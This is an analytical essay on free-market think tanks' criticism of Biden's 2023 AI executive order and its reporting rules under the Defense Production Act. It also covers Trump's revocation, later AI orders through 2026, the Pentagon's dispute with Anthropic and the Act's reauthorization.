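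Both were right about determined deceivers. The second section of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), promised labels that would let Americans determine when content is made with AI "and when it is not". Watermarks on AI content can't show the latter, because a picture without one may still be made with AI. But most AI-made pictures don't come from skilled deceivers, and a label can help people who see them. The order's plans also included ways to authenticate genuine content, which don't depend on a forger's cooperation.

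People need more help recognizing AI-made images than they did in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 3 December 2026, American adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-made about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. So people can't reliably identify AI-made images by eye, though this doesn't show that watermarks work well. The European Union and California have gone further than Biden did. The newsletter The Signal (2026) reported that both began requiring machine-readable marks on AI-made images, video and audio on 2 August 2026.

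### What regulators can know

Melugin's article for the Competitive Enterprise Institute rests on an older free-market argument that no agency can collect all the knowledge about what people want and what works, because it is spread across many buyers and sellers. On this view, regulators who set standards in advance will make mistakes, and their rules will weaken the market forces that would otherwise deal with unforeseen problems. Melugin accepted that some of the order's concerns might be valid, and wrote that "obvious national-security risks are one thing".

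That exception makes the argument from dispersed knowledge weaker against section 4.2 than against the order's plans for hiring, housing and consumer products. A company can learn from the market that customers dislike its product, but markets are much worse at making it pay for harm to strangers, and the victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack may not be its customers.

International Policy Digest's article agreed that the government knows far less than AI companies about the technology and where it is heading, but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that governments will regulate AI at some point whatever Republicans want, and that officials should write narrower rules once they have seen companies' data and hired people who can interpret it. The article counted 19 tasks and provisions in the order for staffing the federal AI workforce, and 11 on immigration and recruiting talent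 from abroad.

This is a plausible answer to the complaint that regulators know too little. But the claim that regulation would "actually decrease" is a prediction, and Trump revoked the order before anyone could test it. Better-informed officials might equally find more to regulate. Hiring was also likely to be hard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center warned that new PhDs would generally prefer a salary of $800,000 in industry, and that a shortage of experts in government would make arbitrary enforcement more likely.

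Melugin also expected federal purchasing to distort products. The government buys so much that companies may design their AI around its requirements and sell the same design to everyone else. Thierer made the same point in the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, warning that officials could use contracts and grants to regulate indirectly. The risk is real, but any large customer has to decide what it will buy, and neither Melugin nor Thierer proposed a way to tell a sensible specification from a political one. CEI at least applied the argument to both parties, since its *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan* later warned against federal steering under Trump.

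### Developers outside American law

Melugin compared the order with gun control, which restrains people who obey the law more than people who get weapons illegally. On this view, American companies would slow down while developers in China and Russia carried on. Bailey likewise expected foreign competitors to overtake American companies.

The reporting requirement could not reach a Chinese company training a model in China. BIS's draft in the Federal Register covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, the companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. But the order also tried to deal with foreigners who used American machines. Cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who trained large models and make sure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities, including names, means of payment and internet addresses. Biden drew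 attention to these provisions in his letter to the Speaker of the House, printed with the White House text, but Melugin's article does not discuss them.

The comparison to gun control also fits the reporting requirement poorly. Gun laws can stop someone from owning a weapon, but a company that had reported could still train and release its model. The competitive damage therefore depended on how much work the reports took, which BIS estimated at 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined.

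Foreign developers have since come closer to the American ones. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI described Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, as closing in on American models released only months earlier. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. The order can't have slowed American companies after that, and the one mandatory survey they had faced before then seems much too small a burden to explain why the gap narrowed. R1 supports a narrower version of Melugin's point, that reports from American developers alone would have given the government an incomplete picture of the world's powerful models.

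### Where other critics disagreed with CEI

The free-market critics all disliked the order, but they objected to different parts of it. Thierer worried more about what agencies might do later than about any single duty it imposed. He feared that they would turn NIST's voluntary advice on managing AI risk into a "back-door regulatory regime", and that the Federal Trade Commission would take the order as an invitation to harass AI companies. Like Bailey, he welcomed the plans to make it easier for skilled immigrants to get visas, and he told Congress in March 2024 that some other provisions were "more reasonable". He also said the order treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", but that phrase describes a licensing system, which Biden had not created.

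Abbott focused on competition and equity. He thought the clause telling agencies to address "concentrated control of key inputs" might discourage large companies from making efficient purchases and contracts. He also argued that the Federal Trade Commission almost certainly had no power to write rules on competition, and that the equity provisions could skew hiring, public benefits and government contracts.

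Abbott quoted Broughel with approval but differed from CEI on security. He skipped section 4 and wrote that the parts on national defense and homeland security "may be well-grounded", though he said he was not qualified to comment on them. He wanted the administration to withdraw the harmful provisions and keep those that addressed core federal concerns. That might well have preserved the reporting requirement, the part of the order that Broughel criticized in most detail.

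Abbott overstated the order's reach in one place. He wrote that it "directs" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to combat discrimination in housing and credit, but the bureau is an independent regulator, so Biden could only encourage it to act. Broughel was more careful, writing that the order "directs or makes requests of" agencies.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance saw political favors in the order and called its support for collective bargaining a gesture to labor unions. It worried that the Justice Department would find discrimination wherever an algorithm produced unequal results, even if nobody had intended them. It also distrusted the phrase "national security", which earlier administrations had used to justify tariffs on metal from allies. It argued that agencies already had plenty of authority over AI under existing law, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the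 order as a "stunning expansion of federal authority".

The complaint about breadth was better founded than most of those about the reports. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, which thought a hands-off approach to AI would probably fail, still warned of "regulatory crossfire" among agencies claiming authority over the same conduct. It also doubted the White House could coordinate so much work at once. A shorter order limited to security would have avoided much of this criticism, including most of Abbott's.

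### Broughel's method for counting lives

Broughel's best-known line about the order, that it "could well be the biggest policy mistake of my lifetime", is usually quoted without "could well be". Bailey includes those words, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute page that repeats Newsmax's version omits them. Even with them, it is a remarkable claim about an order made up mostly of studies and guidelines.

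Five weeks later, Broughel's comment to OMB for the Competitive Enterprise Institute was far milder. Under the draft rules, agencies would have to assess the impact of AI systems that affect people's rights or safety, guard against discrimination and monitor the systems in use. Broughel accepted some of this and mainly wanted more formal risk analysis. One can consistently oppose rules for private companies and accept them for the government, but the draft was one of the order's main products, and he treated it as worth improving.

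The comment also recommends that officials follow a ten-step method before they regulate. The method comes from *How Risk Analysis Can Improve Wisconsin Regulations and Save Lives* (Broughel and Chambers 2023), a book chapter that Broughel attached. It starts from the idea that "richer is safer", a phrase of the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. By this reasoning, a costly rule leaves people with less to spend on their own health and safety. Broughel and Chambers call the loss of income that leads to one additional death the "value of an induced death". Two of Broughel's earlier studies put it at $38.6 million and $108.6 million, and the chapter uses a figure near the midpoint, $75 million.

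Suppose, for example, that a rule makes government hospitals run extra checks on AI tools that read medical scans.

1. The analyst asks whether the rule saves lives directly. It does, by catching faulty tools.
2. It saves an estimated five lives.
3. The checks cost $240 million over several years.
4. They also save $40 million by preventing repeat scans, so the net cost is $200 million.
5. Some of that money would otherwise have gone into investments and grown, so the analyst adds the lost returns.
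6. The present value of all costs, after savings, comes to $300 million.
7. The cost per life saved is $300 million ÷ 5 = $60 million.
8. This is below $75 million, so the rule reduces the risk of death. It leads to $300 million ÷ $75 million = 4 deaths and prevents 5.
9. The analyst checks whether the result will reverse later, for instance because the lost returns keep growing.
10. A table records costs, lives saved and risk over time.

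The result depends heavily on the cutoff. At $38.6 million the same rule would lead to about 7.8 deaths, more than it would prevent, and at $108.6 million it would lead to about 2.8. Broughel and Chambers concede that newer studies, including their own, do not fully solve the statistical problems of earlier work. One problem is that lower income leads to illness, but illness also lowers income.

Broughel did not apply the method to the reporting requirement, but a rough calculation is possible. If each hour costs $500, BIS's estimate implies a cost of $2.5 million a year. At one induced death per $75 million, that is one death every 30 years. The reports would therefore have justified their direct cost if they had reduced the yearly chance of a disaster killing 100,000 people by about one in three million. Nobody knows whether they would have, and the method offers no way to estimate it.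 The calculation also leaves out the cost of any delay to useful products, which could have been far larger than the cost of the paperwork. CEI's case against the reports depends on the cost of delay, but Broughel never estimated it.

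## The order's revocation and how CEI judged later presidential action on AI

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. The same order revoked many of Biden's other directives and set no new AI policy.

The revocation withdrew Biden's instructions, but guidance that agencies had already issued remained until somebody changed it. On 23 January Trump therefore signed a second order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to O'Brien and Parvini's Associated Press report, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025), officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy, and write an AI action plan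 within 180 days.

### What lapsed and what survived

The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that, according to the Biden administration, the agencies had by then met all their goals except for a few deadlines that fell in 2025. O'Brien and Parvini described the reporting requirement as the one major piece that remained. Because this duty was ongoing, Trump could end it immediately, unlike the studies that agencies had already completed.

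The proposed reporting rule, apparently still a draft, lost its purpose at the same time. But Trump did not change section 705 of the DPA, which gave the rule its legal basis. He or a later president could order another survey of AI developers without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

The White House budget office had issued two memoranda under Biden's order, one in March 2024 on how agencies use AI and another that October on how they buy it. Trump told the office to revise and reissue them. Two orders that Biden signed in January 2025, one on data centers and one on cybersecurity, remained in force at first.

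CEI got the result it wanted, but there is no sign that it or the other free-market critics caused the revocation. The Trump administration said that Biden had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies, which is close to what Broughel had written. But many people held that view, and the complaint about ideology had other sources. O'Brien and Parvini linked it to Elon Musk's attacks on "woke AI". Neither the platform nor the administration's stated reasons included the argument that Biden had misused the DPA.

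The R Street Institute said Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and returned AI policy to "a more sensible and constitutional footing". It wanted the budget office to return to the first Trump administration's January 2020 memorandum, which told agencies to consider leaving new AI applications unregulated. It expected some of Biden's creations to survive, especially NIST's AI Safety Institute, which some in Congress and industry wanted to keep. R Street thought Congress should pass a law authorizing the institute if it wanted one, the same standard R Street had applied to Biden.

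Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science and technology office, called the 23 January order "backward looking" because agencies would now spend their time reviewing programs that were already helping people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called the change irresponsible and argued that there was "no evidence" that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back (EPIC, 2025). That is a fair reply to Broughel's warnings about delay, although after a single survey there was also little evidence that the reports had protected anyone.

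### CEI and the AI Action Plan of July 2025

Trump's action plan was CEI's first large test under a Republican president. The plan aimed to keep America ahead of China, and much of it was about removing regulation. Four CEI experts responded the day the White House published it.

Melugin, who also wrote one of CEI's two main articles against Biden's order, called the plan "a mixed bag". She liked its resistance to state AI laws and its review of Federal Trade Commission actions that might discourage investment. But she thought it put "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently", a criticism close to the one she made of Biden's regulators in 2023.

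Wayne Crews, who studies regulation at CEI, wrote in the same statement that the plan risked repeating faults in earlier orders by Biden and Trump. He objected to a larger federal role in choosing data center sites, to subsidies for AI exports through the Export-Import Bank, and to bigger roles for NIST and the Department of Homeland Security. His reasons were partly political. He wrote that powers Trump built up would be "exploitable by tomorrow's progressives". Ryan Young, a CEI economist, was harsher, calling the export policies corporate welfare. He also compared the plan's push for international AI standards with the European Union's USB-C charger rule, which he expects to keep an old technology in use after better ones appear.

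CEI was less critical of efforts to remove ideology from AI. Melugin called getting "woke" aspects out of AI "a reasonable course correction", although she asked who would distinguish bias from a minority opinion. Crews thought "un-woke AI" was "great" but no guarantee of light regulation. In 2023 Melugin had warned that federal purchasing would shape the products everyone else bought. Government requests for models free of one political slant can have the same effect, but neither Melugin nor Crews argued this as forcefully as one would expect.

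CEI's tone was also milder, and nobody there called the plan a contender for the biggest policy mistake of a lifetime. The change in tone is partly reasonable, since the plan removed rules as well as adding programs and did not require AI developers to report to the government.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", an order much closer in subject to section 4.2. It set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. While the order was being planned, Lawfare expected it to increase information sharing between AI developers and the government's cybersecurity programs, so that both could find the risks of new models sooner. Lawfare saw this as the end of a period in which the administration had preferred not to act until existing law proved inadequate.

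Biden and Trump both wanted the government to know more about powerful models. Companies that willfully ignored Biden's reporting requirement risked the DPA's criminal penalties, but companies can legally decline Trump's review. In 2023 a company could also work out for itself whether a training run would exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas under the 2026 order the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered.

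In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Crews praised the administration for rejecting "formal licensing and preclearance of AI models", and Melugin said the order "wisely stops short" of mandatory licensing. Biden's order had not required a licence or clearance either. The difference is that Trump made participation voluntary. That is also why CEI did not repeat its legal objections, since a president does not need power from Congress to invite companies to cooperate.

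Crews worried mainly that, as the system developed, officials would identify the "frontier" models, choose certain companies as "trusted partners" and help coordinate the release of models. He feared this could "transform voluntary collaboration into an unofficial system of AI governance". Melugin saw "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach" and wanted Congress to consider carefully how to balance safety against innovation.

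Crews's objection to a growing government role in deciding which models are at the frontier is hard to reconcile with Broughel's article, which objected to a fixed compute threshold because it was a crude measure of risk. Any scheme limited to the most powerful models has to select them by a rule or by somebody's judgement, and a cruder rule leaves officials less room for favoritism. CEI could answer that the government should have no such scheme, but its experts did not quite say so in June, when Crews called efforts to strengthen cybersecurity "legitimate".

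Crews's broadest claim was that "AI's greatest danger is not technological misalignment but political misalignment". AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. Crews used "misalignment by design" to mean the growing fusion of government priorities with private innovation. He pointed out that the government is not a neutral referee, since it funds, buys and regulates AI and puts it to military use. This is a good reason to watch the government closely, but it does not show that the political danger is greater than the technological one, and Crews did not compare the two.

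### The threat against Anthropic

He could have cited a strong example of political pressure from three months earlier. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, and threatened to compel the company under the DPA if it refused.

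Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and called this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of the Act to gather information. Title I clearly lets the government have its orders filled first, but it is less clear that the government can use it to force a company to supply something it does not sell. Commerce Department regulations generally let companies reject orders for items they do not supply. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits was the same product on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it offered no such product to anyone. Anthropic's case would have been stronger if Hegseth had demanded that it retrain the model to remove its restrictions, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

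Rozenshtein also thought the major questions doctrine could count against the government. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine, which Melugin had invoked against Biden, to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

The dispute over the DPA never reached that stage. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by that Friday. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was to keep serving the military for a six-month transition, and it promised to challenge any such designation in court. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Duffy called the designation "a legally dubious power play".

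Several free-market groups objected. Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon might stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but argued that forcing the company to comply went beyond "normal government villainy". The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* argued that the two threats were incoherent because, within a week, the Pentagon had treated the same technology as vital to national defense and as a danger to it. The Cato Institute's *Expert Available* (2026) publicized a post by its technology policy fellow Jennifer Huddleston, who called the threat an overstep by the executive branch. She warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to them, and that foreign governments might copy the tactic.

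Reason and R Street had both opposed Biden's order, so they held the two presidents to a similar standard. CEI does not appear to have commented on the threat, so its view is unclear.

### The DPA's expiry date

Congress has to renew most of the DPA periodically, including section 705. In December 2025 it used the annual defense bill to move the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The need for renewal gave free-market critics a chance to push for the law to be rewritten or allowed to lapse.

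Members of a House subcommittee had already introduced a bill to rewrite the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a five-year extension, to 30 September 2031, with new limits on Title I. A president could use Title I's power to put government orders first only to deal with a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The proposal to add this condition is further evidence that the Act does not already contain it, although many critics of Biden's order had argued as if it did. The limit would also be modest, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

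The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Congress instead used a clause in a temporary spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record and published by govinfo, to move the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the spending bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), so the Act did not lapse.

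Government funding runs out on the same day, 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another temporary spending bill was the most likely outcome. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first step on 3 December towards combining such a bill with the annual defense bill. Congress could extend the DPA in either bill, as it has done in both kinds within the past year, but it had not yet passed an extension.

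The administration has reasons to want one. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for the 2027 fiscal year, and the Energy Department is drawing on a separate $1 billion that Republicans set aside in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Trump's officials justified the pipeline funding by declaring natural gas capacity critical to defense.

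Chilson had complained in 2024 that Biden's reading of the Act had no limiting principle, and the pipeline suggests that the problem is not limited to AI. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for subsidizing favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense".

### Federal oversight in December 2026

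On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

Like the June order, the accord relies on companies' consent, whereas section 4.2 relied on the DPA. The accord is also relevant to Crews's warning about unofficial governance, because the companies have made promises to the White House that no law requires. How voluntary those promises are in practice depends on what would happen to a company that broke them. CEI does not appear to have responded to the accord.

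Members of Congress have meanwhile proposed bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by early December.

CEI's complaint that Biden acted without Congress would not apply to such a law, though its policy objections still could. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.
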